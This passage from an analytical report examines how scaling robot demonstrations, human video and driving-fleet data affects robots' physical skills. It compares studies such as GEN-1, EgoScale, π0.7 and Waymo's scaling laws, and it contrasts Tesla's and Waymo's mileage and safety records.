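Later work has tried to overcome these limits. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) builds robot controllers on V-JEPA's descriptions of video. Before any robot training, it trains the predictor on everyday video with no record of actions, in the hope that what the predictor learns about how scenes change will carry over to control. *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several world models that work on different time scales. A model that predicts in larger steps could in principle set the intermediate goals that a person had to provide for V-JEPA 2.

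*RoboJEPA* (2026) addresses the question of data most directly. It keeps the V-JEPA encoder frozen, replaces the 62 hours of recordings with a large mixture of demonstrations from several types of robot, and studies how prediction improves with more parameters and more demonstrations. Progress with this method again depends on recordings that include actions, which are the scarcest and most expensive kind of real-world data.

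## Experiments on robots: what more demonstrations buy

When recordings include actions, researchers can test the physical-skill claim directly by adding demonstrations and counting how often the robot succeeds. More data has helped in nearly all of these experiments. The size of the improvement depends less on the hours recorded than on how varied the recordings are and how precisely they capture what the hands did.

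### How a model learns to move a robot

Many general-purpose robot policies are now vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers start with a model that has already learned from text and images on the web, then train it to output movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how this works at the start-up Physical Intelligence:

1. Each training example contains images from several cameras, the positions of the robot's joints, an instruction such as "open the fridge door", and the movements that followed.
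2. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters processes the images and the instruction.
3. A smaller network with 860 million parameters, the action expert, uses the result to predict a short sequence of movements.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded movements more likely.
5. When the model controls a robot, the robot often carries out only the first part of the sequence before the model looks again and predicts a new one.

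The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement. This helps because people do the same job in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that predicted the average movement would knock the cup over.

### Variety matters more than repetition

For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a team from Tsinghua University and two institutes in Shanghai collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on physical robots. The demonstrators used handheld grippers instead of steering a robot, so they could easily work in many rooms. The team trained each policy on a single task. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad, facing forwards. Testers awarded points for each step, and the team converted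 the points to a score between 0 and 1.

Policies trained on eight objects in one room scored above 0.8 with new objects, and those trained on 32 objects scored above 0.9. New rooms were harder, but scores there also kept rising as the team added rooms to the training data.

Adding demonstrations with the same rooms and objects soon stopped helping. With 32 rooms and a different object in each, scores levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per room. With 16 rooms and 64 objects, they levelled off at 800, and using the full set of more than 6,400 made little difference. Some theories of scaling predict this, because another recording of a familiar situation teaches the model nothing new.

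The team then used the same method (32 rooms, one object in each, 50 demonstrations per room) to teach the robot to fold a towel and unplug a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon. In unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects, the robot succeeded 87.5% of the time with towels and 90% with chargers.

The gap between the policies' scores and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of rooms or objects. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, put the exponents between about 0.45 and 0.84, so halving the gap took between 2.3 and 4.7 times as many rooms or objects. This is faster than for text, where halving the part of the loss due to limited data takes about 6.7 times as much data. But each fit used only six points and assumed that enough data would lead to a perfect score.

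The team's formula predicts that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take demonstrations from 1,191 rooms, 37 times as many rooms as they used. At 50 demonstrations per room, that is about 60,000 demonstrations, more than the whole study collected. They did not test the prediction.

Half an afternoon per task is little work for a 90% success rate. If a household robot needed 1,000 such skills, four people could record them all in 500 afternoons. But the robot would complete a chore that required ten of these skills in a row only about 35% of the time, and getting each skill close to perfect might take 37 times as much recording. The 500-afternoon estimate assumes that people have to record every skill separately, because the team did not test whether a policy could learn one task from demonstrations of another.

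Part of the success came from passive images, because the policies used an image encoder already trained on a large collection of pictures. When the same network was trained from scratch, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. This supports the physical-skill claim for recordings without actions, although the robot still needed demonstrations.

### What pooling hundreds of papers adds

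Sartor and Thompson looked for a broader pattern in 327 papers on robot models and on language models used in robotics. Only 13% of the papers tested the effect of scale. They extracted 147 experiments on data and 43 on model size, each with at least three measurements, as well as 24 on compute that all came from one paper. They fitted a separate power law to each experiment and concluded that robots' success rates improve with scale, notably faster than language models do.

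The first conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for the second is weak. Their power law has three adjustable numbers, so it can usually pass exactly through three points whether or not the true relation is a power law. They also compared success rates for robots with prediction error for text. The exponents they used for text came from Kaplan and colleagues, whose formula doesn't include a minimum error, which makes progress look slower. The sample may also be biased, since researchers who add data and see no improvement have less reason to report it.

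### What companies have measured, and what they have shown

Companies have much larger datasets than universities, but they also sell the models they train on them. Generalist, a start-up, offers its latest model to early customers, and Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers in October 2026. A measured scaling curve from either company deserves more weight than a video, because a company can choose which tasks to film.

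Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) reports the largest measured scaling curve. The company had 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. It pretrained models on different amounts of this data, then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks. The error in predicting the next movement fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 7 billion kept improving, much as Hestness and colleagues had found with speech.

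In the Tsinghua-led team's experiments, prediction error was often a poor guide to how robots performed in the real world. Generalist partly addressed this with blind comparisons on physical robots, in which models with more pretraining data succeeded more often after training on 5.6 hours of task-specific data. This is good evidence that the recordings helped, because the company varied only the amount of pretraining data.

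Generalist also concluded that the quality and variety of data matter more than volume. In its published comparison of eight pretraining datasets, the differences were smaller than this conclusion suggests, as error on dexterity tasks varied by less than 5%. Small differences in error can still matter on a long task.

In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, which it had trained on half a million hours of data, about 31 times the time a four-year-old has spent awake. All of the pretraining data came from people wearing recording devices, not robots. The company then used about one hour of robot data for each task.

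| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

This result is impressive, but more data can't explain most of it. The average failure rate fell from 36% to 1%, while the amount of recorded data less than doubled. If the extra data alone had caused that drop, the exponent would be almost 6, about seven times the highest exponent in the Tsinghua-led experiments. Generalist also changed the pretraining method, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and improved how the model runs on the robot. The improvement from no pretraining to GEN-0 is better evidence for the value of recordings.

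Generalist acknowledges that not every task it tried reached 99% success. Its videos show GEN-1 folding 200 boxes and packing 1,800 blocks without a mistake. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time has a 13% chance of folding 200 boxes in a row, so that video may show a lucky run. At the same success rate, the chance of packing 1,800 blocks in a row would be about one in 70 million, so the robot must be far more reliable than 99% at packing blocks.

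Physical Intelligence's recent evidence is mostly demonstrations of new abilities. Its *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had recorded laundry folding only on other robots. The model succeeded about as often as expert operators who had an average of 375 hours of experience with robots but were steering those arms through the task for the first time.

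When the company told the same model to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the model completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person gave it spoken instructions for each step. The company had not collected demonstrations of this task, but a long search of the training data found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with related recordings from the open DROID collection. The model had therefore been trained on something similar, but it still had to combine that with skills learned from other data.

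Ai and colleagues found that adding more data does not work by itself. Their collection included slow demonstrations, failures and robots' own attempts, and a model trained on all of this without labels would average good and bad behaviour. They labelled the recordings with their speed, their quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes, so that they could later prompt the model for fast, high-quality work. With these labels, varied data improved the model. Anyone who collects recordings on a large scale therefore also has to describe how well each job went.

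### Can recordings of people replace recordings of robots?

Human video is much cheaper than robot data, so it matters a lot whether robots can learn from it. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) treated a person as another kind of robot. Software tracked the hands in head-camera video and converted their motion into the format used for a robot's grippers. They then trained the model on equal parts human and robot recordings.

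The team collected 3 to 5 hours of human video for each of four tasks. Each video showed something missing from the robot recordings, such as an unfamiliar kitchen or a new rule for sorting eggs by colour. Success at tidying a spice rack in the unfamiliar kitchen rose from 32% to 71%, success at tidying a dresser in an unfamiliar home from 25% to 50%, and accuracy at sorting eggs from 57% to 78%.

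These gains appeared only when the model had first trained on a wide range of robots, places and tasks. Without that training, the model represented human and robot recordings quite differently, and the human video did not help. In this experiment, human video was therefore useful only as a supplement to a large collection of robot data.

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026) used far more human video and no robot data in pretraining. The team, mostly from Nvidia, pretrained a VLA on 20,854 hours of head-camera video from almost 10,000 places. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 independently moving joints. The team then trained the model on robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as separating one card from a deck and transferring liquid with a syringe, with 100 demonstrations for most tasks.

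The average task score, which gave credit for partial completion, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. The error in predicting people's movements in new videos also fell steadily. Zheng and colleagues fitted five data sizes with

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

where L is the error and D is described as the number of hours. The fit is almost perfect, with an R² of 0.998, but the printed formula can't be right. It gives a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squared errors. A likely explanation is that D counts thousands of hours. The error would then be 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000, and would reach zero at about 3 million.

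People's movements are never completely predictable, so the curve has to flatten before that point. Memories.ai may find out where if it meets its target of more than 10 million hours. A logarithmic curve has diminishing returns, although Zheng and colleagues say they see none. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours lowers the error no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes ten times as much new recording.

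They also tested how few robot demonstrations the model needed. After training on another 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings of similar table-top tasks, it needed only one robot demonstration of a new task, plus 100 human ones for each object. It scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing bottles. Versions that skipped either the large collection or the smaller matched one failed.

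Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, found much smaller gains. They tested a VLA and a world-action model, which learns to predict future video as well as movements. For each, they increased the human video a hundredfold, from about 18 to 1,850 hours, while keeping the robot data and the amount of training fixed. Both models were then trained further on a set of simulated kitchen tasks. With the larger amount of video, the VLA's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, and the world-action model's from 39.6% to 45.4%.

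Each of these figures comes from 240 trials, so the gains amount to 13 and 14 extra successes. Either gain alone could easily be chance, but the improvement in both models is more convincing. The error in predicting how a real robot's wrist would move fell by about 20% for both. At that rate, halving the error would take roughly 100,000 times as much video. Predictions of finger position and wrist rotation did not improve consistently.

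Variety again seemed to matter more than quantity. Training with human video from a single source gave 2.8 to 5.7 times the wrist error of training with a mixed collection of about the same size. Yuan and colleagues note that differences in the robot data contributed to this gap, but it is much larger than the 20% gain from a hundred times as much video. They also discarded about nine tenths of the 18,000 hours they started with. If other collections need similar filtering, a million hours of raw recordings would yield only about 100,000 useful hours.

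In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of human video help. They work for GigaAI, which develops the model they tested. They pretrained versions of the model with and without 7,831 hours of head-camera video, trained each on the same robot demonstrations, and ran 80 trials on physical robots.

| Pretraining data | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Robot and simulated recordings only | 50.0% |
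| Human video added | 52.5% |
| Arm movements added | 56.3% |
| Finger movements added | 65.0% |
| The same, without the robot recordings | 63.8% |

The video alone produced only two more successes in 80 trials, while labels for finger movements produced seven. Leaving out the 346 hours of real robot recordings led to just one fewer success. With so few trials, differences of a few points mean little, but a separate score for partial progress showed the same pattern. Success also improved each time the team added another quarter of the human video.

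### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Human video compared | Finger labels | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues | None or 3 to 5 hours per task | None | Real robots | 32% to 71% on one task |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Joint angles | Real robots | Score of 0.30 to 0.71 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 18 to 1,850 hours | Fingertip positions | Simulation | 38.3% to 43.8%, 39.6% to 45.4% |
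| Ma and colleagues | None to 7,831 hours | Joint angles | Real robots | 50% to 65% |

The way researchers labelled the fingers probably explains much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues trained their models to predict where each fingertip would be, and a separate program calculated how the robot should bend its joints. Zheng and colleagues had tried a similar method and found it unreliable, because small errors in fingertip position led to implausible hand shapes and lost grips. Zheng and colleagues got their most consistent results with joint angles, which Ma and colleagues also used.

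The amounts of video also barely overlap. Yuan and colleagues' largest collection was near the bottom of Zheng and colleagues' range, so the Yuan results don't rule out larger gains beyond 2,000 hours. However, quantity can't fully explain the different results, because Zheng and colleagues saw clear improvements with each increase from 1,000 hours, and on a logarithmic curve each added hour should help most when there is little data.

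The studies also measured prediction error on different recordings. Yuan and colleagues measured how well human video helped a model predict a robot's movements, while Zheng and colleagues' nearly perfect curve shows how well their model predicted other people's movements. Predicting people's movements is easier because the test resembles the training data. Zheng and colleagues found that the error on human movements tracked the robot's task score, but only across five versions of one model.

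Kareer and colleagues needed so little video because their model already had most of the necessary skills and they filmed exactly what the robot was missing. This is consistent with the theoretical result that choosing examples well can greatly reduce the data needed. A developer who knows where a robot fails may gain more from three hours of video that targets those failures than from another thousand hours of general footage.

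All four studies partly support the physical-skill claim. They offer little support for the sufficiency claim, because every model also needed robot recordings and most tests covered only a few tasks. None of the studies measured reasoning outside physical tasks.

### The missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, has a more basic objection to learning dexterity from video. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, and video doesn't record touch or force. In Brooks's view, AI succeeded with speech and images partly because people already had good ways to capture them, and there is nothing comparable for touch. If he is right, collecting more video will not provide the missing information about touch.

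Yuan and colleagues' results are consistent with this objection. Human video helped with wrist movements, which a camera can see well, but didn't consistently help with finger movements. Yuan and colleagues point out that during contact, even a small error in position changes which part of a finger touches the object. But poor labels could also explain this result, and Ma and colleagues improved real-world success by adding better finger labels without any touch data.

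A robot may often be able to make up for missing touch by watching what happens. If a cup starts to slip, a camera can record the movement. Ma and colleagues' model uses only camera images and the robot's joint positions, and its advantage over the next-best system was largest on preparing fruit juice and picking up eggs. But the hand often hides the point of contact, and by the time an egg visibly cracks, it is too late to loosen the grip.

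Researchers can also test the objection by giving the same model touch sensors. Bench2Dex, a simulated test of two-handed tasks, includes results for two versions of Nvidia's robot model GR00T with and without touch.

| Model | Without touch | With touch |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 24.9% | 25.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 27.2% | 29.7% |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.6 | 51.4% | not tested |

Touch helped both versions only a little. GigaWorld-Policy-0.6 did far better than either without touch, so other differences between models currently matter more. This is weaker evidence against Brooks than it seems, because simulated touch leaves out much of what real skin detects, and a model trained on little touch data may not have learned to use it. The best model also still failed almost half the time.

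A second simulated test, HandsOn, gives mixed evidence on whether contact is the main difficulty. GigaWorld-Policy-0.6 succeeded on 44.5% of basic tasks but only 24.3% of those that involve a lot of contact. It also succeeded on only 22.7% of tasks that involve using objects for their purpose, so the lack of touch can't be the only problem. OpenAI's GPT-6, which controlled the robot by issuing commands to move its arms, succeeded on 5.2% of all the tasks, so strong general reasoning isn't enough for skilled manipulation.

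Developers could also accept Brooks's objection and still use video. A model could learn from video where to reach and what to do, then learn how hard to press from a much smaller set of recordings that include touch. Ma and colleagues cite DexTacWAM, a model that predicts both future video and contact at several fingers. Collecting touch data would still be slow because somebody has to wear or operate the sensors, and no archive of such recordings is nearly as large as the supply of online video.

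### Simulation and practice

Developers can avoid some of this collection by training robots in simulation. Sartor and Thompson point out that the amount of simulated data grows with computing power. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one policy on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies, divided almost equally among humanoids, four-legged robots and six-legged robots. The policy then controlled real robots without further training, even when the team restricted the movement of some joints.

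Those robots have legs, and a foot on the floor is much easier to simulate than fingers on a shirt. Simulation plays a smaller part in training the robots with hands described above. It accounts for 77 of the roughly 8,250 hours in Ma and colleagues' pretraining data, less than 1%, and Generalist built GEN-1's base model without any. For these robots, simulation is more useful for testing than for training. Bench2Dex runs 5,200 simulated trials for each model, which gives a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with about 11 for Ma and colleagues' 80 physical trials.

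Robots can also improve by practising in the real world, which can help with problems that demonstrations can't fix, such as slowness. Operators move slowly and carefully, so a policy that imitates them is slow too. Generalist's GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0. The company says GEN-1 became faster than its demonstrations partly by learning from experience. Physical Intelligence reports that reinforcement learning speeds up precise tasks with only a few hours of data.

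Besides practice, editing existing demonstrations can make a robot faster. Ma and colleagues trained a model on demonstrations with some of the frames removed, so that each predicted sequence covered more of the task. At the highest speed, the robot tidied a table in 40 seconds instead of 82, and succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. When they instead trained a model at normal speed and skipped some of its movements, the robot succeeded in only 10.

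Practice also produces recordings that can help train other models. Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, then added recordings of their attempts to the training data for π0.7, a general model. π0.7 matched the specialists' success rates on all three jobs and was sometimes faster. This is a modest version of the learning from experience that Silver and Sutton recommend, because robots produce better data as they improve.

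Practice still takes human work. People labelled the quality of the attempts in π0.7's data and marked where the robot had made mistakes. Generalist's tests also show how much earlier recordings can help practice get started. A model without pretraining serviced a robot vacuum successfully only 2% of the time, while GEN-0, pretrained on recordings of people, succeeded half the time and so would have far more successful attempts to learn from.

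## Self-driving fleets as a test of large-scale data collection

Driving avoids the main obstacle to collecting robot data, because people already drive for their own reasons and their cars can record them. Tesla says people manually drive its cars more than 30 billion miles a year in the United States alone. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has far fewer cars, but they have driven many more miles than Tesla's with nobody at the wheel. The two companies show what very large amounts of real-world data have achieved outside the laboratory.

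### Scaling laws for driving

Waymo's researchers measured a scaling curve on 5.6 million miles of driving by the company's safety drivers (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*). The paper gives the total as 447,000 hours in one place and about 500,000 in another. Both figures are close to the amount of data used to train Generalist's GEN-1, but Waymo's data is all for one skill, driving.

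A separate perception system gives the model the positions and speeds of nearby road users over the past five seconds, along with the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. The model does not receive camera images. It predicts how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds, choosing each small movement from a fixed set of tokens, so training works much as it does for a language model.

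Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters. The loss fell as a power law in compute. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.63, and the best number of training examples grew as compute to the power 0.44. The team summarises this as the model growing 1.5 times as fast as the data. With a thousand times the compute, the best model would be about 78 times larger and train on about 21 times as many examples. For text, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both model size and data about 32 times for the same increase in compute.

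Driving still takes a lot of data. At the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it trained on far more data for its size. The team suspects this is because most driving is in a straight line, so it takes a lot of driving data to get enough examples of everything else.

The curve also began to level off at the largest budgets. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that their dataset was too small and repetitive, or that the perception system left out useful details, though traffic may simply be unpredictable beyond that point.

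They also tested whether a model can learn to drive by watching others. They removed the Waymo car's own path from the training data, then measured how well the model predicted it. Ten miles of watching other road users helped the model as much as two to three miles of a safety driver's own driving. This supports the physical-skill claim for recordings of other people's actions, although Waymo's cars made all the recordings, and those from a street-corner camera might be less useful.

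### From predicting a driver to driving

A model that predicts drivers well may still drive badly. Baniodeh and colleagues checked this by giving their models a route and letting them drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car crashed or went much farther or less far than the human driver had, so the test measures resemblance to a human driver as well as safety. Failures fell along with the loss as training compute rose. But the models covered only a little over two orders of magnitude of compute, so the team does not claim a scaling law for failures.

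Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, got a less encouraging result. Their model, built at Nvidia, goes straight from camera images to a planned path. They trained it on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries and measured how far its predicted position was from the true one after three seconds. From the fitted curve, they estimated how much more data each further improvement would take:

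| Reduction in error | Extra hours of driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 |
| 3% | 29,000 |
| 5% | 273,000 |

Even these figures may be optimistic. A curve fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an accuracy that took 8,192 hours.

However, the table mostly describes one small network, and extra data looks useless when a model is too small, as it did with speech and robots. According to the same curve, unlimited data would reduce this network's error by less than 7%. A larger network, with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million, matched the smaller one's best accuracy with only about 3,000 hours of data.

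In simulation, the cars drove about a kilometre on two quiet stretches of highway before leaving the road. Training on more than 256 hours of data did not increase this distance, and neither did enlarging the part of the network that plans the path, even though the prediction error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Naumann and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the model learning by imitating human drivers. Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so the training data hardly ever shows how to recover. A small error puts the model in an unfamiliar position, where it makes a larger one. More recordings of good driving would not fix this, but recordings of recoveries might.

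Several differences could explain why Waymo's models improved in simulation while Nvidia's stopped improving. Waymo's simulator supplied the same kind of input as the training data, while Nvidia's model was trained on real images but tested on computer-generated ones. Waymo also enlarged its models along with the data and chose each plan from 128 candidates.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines what small research models learned from nine-second driving scenes in an open Waymo dataset. A model that copied human drivers improved with more data up to about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours, and then levelled off. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict, from each model's internal numbers, where the surrounding cars were about to go.

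With more data, the models became better at disregarding cars that didn't matter, but they did not become good at detecting the dangerous one. Before a collision, the car they were about to hit became prominent in their internal numbers only in the last second, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels 44 feet. Jeon and colleagues also edited the internal numbers to change where a model predicted another car would go. The planned path changed in roughly 60% of these tests, often to a safer one. So the models could often plan around a danger, but they detected it too late.

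A second model was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator instead of by copying people. This reduced collisions far more than adding recordings did. The model got 99% of the way to its goals on average, using at most 10,000 scenes, or 25 hours of recordings. It also noticed dangerous cars late. Neither model is close to a commercial system, and the team had to leave out scenes with traffic lights.

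### How long it takes to record a rare event

Suppose a dangerous situation, such as a mattress falling off a truck ahead, comes up once in a million miles, and a model needs 100 examples to learn how to handle it. A fleet would have to drive 100 million miles on average to record that many, and about 117 million to be 95% sure of recording them. Waymo's 5.6 million miles of training data would contain five or six.

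The table shows how long different fleets would take. The weekly distances for the driverless fleets come from *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

| Fleet | Miles a week | 100 examples at one per million miles | 100 examples at one per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Robotaxi, best week to October 2026 | 558,000 | 3.4 years | 340 years |
| Waymo, April to June 2026 | 3.9 million | 6 months | 49 years |
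| US Teslas driven by hand | about 577 million | 30 hours | 4 months |

The best argument for collecting data from customers' cars is that millions of ordinary drivers encounter far more very rare events than any robotaxi fleet of today's size can.

But the recordings are useful only if someone can find the right moments in them. At 12.5 miles an hour, the average speed in Waymo's dataset, driving 100 million miles takes 8 million hours. A hundred half-minute clips of a rare event, such as a falling mattress, add up to 50 minutes. A company that stored everything would spend most of its storage budget on recordings of empty roads, so it makes more sense for the cars to save only unusual moments, such as sudden braking. Baniodeh and colleagues describe an earlier study of 30,000 hours of driving in which increasing the share of rare situations produced significant gains. Jeon and colleagues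 cite the same study as evidence that adding rare situations is more effective than sampling at random.

Engineers can use simulation to turn one recorded near miss into thousands of versions with different speeds, distances and weather. The driving model can also try a bad response in simulation without hurting anyone, which recordings of careful drivers don't allow. But simulation can't supply a kind of event that nobody has recorded or imagined.

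### Tesla's miles and Waymo's miles

Public totals for the two companies mix very different kinds of driving. Tesla's cars produce four kinds of miles:

- Owners drive by hand, which accounts for the 30 billion miles a year.
- Owners use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes while they watch the road and take over when necessary.
- Tesla's robotaxis carry passengers with an employee on board who can intervene. All of the service's early miles were of this kind.
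- Robotaxis drive with no employee in the car. Tesla began offering such rides in January 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026).

The last kind is the fairest comparison for Waymo's main figure. Waymo reports 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, driven with no human driver, through June 2026. At its spring pace, the total would have passed 350 million by December.

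Tesla's equivalent total is much smaller but has grown quickly. It rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). It had reached about 3.1 million by 18 October, according to a Chinese news brief (DoNews, 2026, *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告*).

On 2 December, Tesla announced that it had reached 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised rides or testing. To get from 3.1 million to 10 million driverless miles in that time, the fleet would have had to average more than a million a week, nearly twice its best week in October. That's possible, since the distance driven in Austin had just risen 30% in a week, but supervised miles could also explain the increase.

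Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", after a week in which Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin, compared with Waymo's 406,000. Lambert points out that Waymo's number was an average from the spring, and that Waymo drove seven times as far as Tesla across all cities.

### How many miles Musk thought it would take

In a 2016 plan for Tesla, Musk estimated that worldwide regulatory approval of self-driving would take about 6 billion miles. In January 2026, he estimated that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Tesla owners in the US now drive 10 billion miles by hand every four months. If those miles count as training data, a shortage of miles alone can't explain why Tesla stayed behind.

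Waymo needed far fewer miles than Musk estimated. By Kothari's account, its first 10 million autonomous miles took ten years and the next 10 million took about one more year. Waymo's count of driverless miles starts in 2020, when it had driven around 20 million autonomous miles, or 1/300 of Musk's first estimate. This shows that a company can start a driverless service without billions of miles from customers. It doesn't quite refute Musk, because he was thinking of cars that could drive almost anywhere, while Waymo began in a small area and expanded city by city.

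### Safety records

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, using the reports that operators must file with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

In total, Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have been in about 58. Waymo did the analysis itself but used public reports that others can check. It adjusted the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for injuries, because people report only about two-thirds of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, still almost four times Waymo's.

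In February, Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who argued that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi is more or less likely to crash than a human driver on an equivalent trip. This is a fair point about minor crashes, which people often don't report, but it is less convincing for serious injuries, where the difference is about twentyfold.

Tesla's robotaxis had a poor early record. EVXL counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000, while human drivers have one police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles. Electrek noted that including unreported crashes brings the human rate closer to one every 200,000 miles, and that every Tesla in the data had a safety monitor on board. Robotaxi companies have to report even very light contact, so these figures probably overstate the gap.

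The driverless service has done better so far. According to DoNews, Tesla reported no injuries and no airbag deployments in the service's first 3.1 million miles, a distance over which it would have expected human drivers to cause about nine injury crashes. That is encouraging, but Waymo would have had only about two injury crashes over the same distance, so luck could easily explain the difference. The distance is also much too short to measure the rate of serious crashes, since an average human driver would probably have had none either.

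Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was in eight crashes in its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four happened in driverless service at about 5 miles an hour or less (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*). The two with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, in tests with a driver on board. Outsiders have had trouble judging such crashes because Tesla withheld its descriptions of them from the federal database, as EVXL reported in February. Waymo and several other operators publish theirs.

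Tesla's record with customers shows little about how the software would perform without a driver. In *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, O'Kane (2025) reported Tesla's claim that customers using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) drove about 5 million miles between major collisions. A few months earlier, volunteers contributing to a tracker described by Fortune (2025) were making a critical intervention about every 340 miles. If both figures were right, drivers intervened nearly 15,000 times for each major collision. Most of those interventions probably didn't prevent a serious crash, and the volunteers may not be typical, but the 5-million-mile figure clearly measures the car and its driver together.

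Crashes during supervised self-driving have also increased. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, counted 950 crashes in which airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026, well over twice as many as a year earlier. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles driven. This may be partly because owners now use the system more in cities, where driving is harder.

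### Why the comparison can't isolate the data

Tesla is not far ahead in self-driving, although it should be if the amount of recorded driving decided the outcome. Other factors therefore matter a great deal, but the comparison can't show how much each one matters.

Tesla relies on cameras, without lidar (which measures distance with lasers), radar or detailed maps, while Waymo uses all of these. Analysts cautioned that Waymo's safety data comes only from urban roads that the company had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A detailed map provides information that a model would otherwise have to learn from recordings, so Waymo may have needed less data partly because it supplied more of that information by hand.

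Tesla and Waymo also took different routes to driverless service. Tesla has tried to improve a driver-assistance system until it no longer needs the driver. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo calls that approach a "false summit", though Waymo has an obvious interest in saying so. Even the number of driverless miles partly reflects how much risk a company accepts and where regulators let it operate. Most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states.

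Tesla's recent growth could still be a delayed benefit of the data it collected. Its driverless fleet went from its first rides to more than half a million miles a week in about nine months, much faster than Waymo's fleet grew early on. But Tesla also started years later, with better chips and training methods, and nobody has published a test that separates the effect of the data from the effects of these advantages.

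### One skill, many thousands of hours

In LeCun's example, a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours. Waymo's researchers used about 22,000 times as much driving to train a model that relied on a perception system to recognise cars. The comparison understates the teenager's experience, which includes years of watching traffic as a passenger. Waymo's cars also now injure far fewer people than an average driver would, a higher standard than a newly licensed teenager is expected to meet. Large-scale data collection has helped make self-driving cars safer than the average driver, but they still don't learn to drive as efficiently as people do.

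All that data also helps with only one skill. Waymo's model outputs a path across a flat map, which wouldn't help a robot fold a shirt. Few other jobs are as easy to record, because most people don't work inside a machine that can log their every movement.

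## Forecasts and expert opinion

Nobody has recorded every human job the way car companies record driving, so any claim about what such recordings would achieve is a forecast. Some researchers have used scaling laws to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, but they usually treat computing power as the main constraint and leave out data supply. Experts who discuss data disagree about how much it matters.

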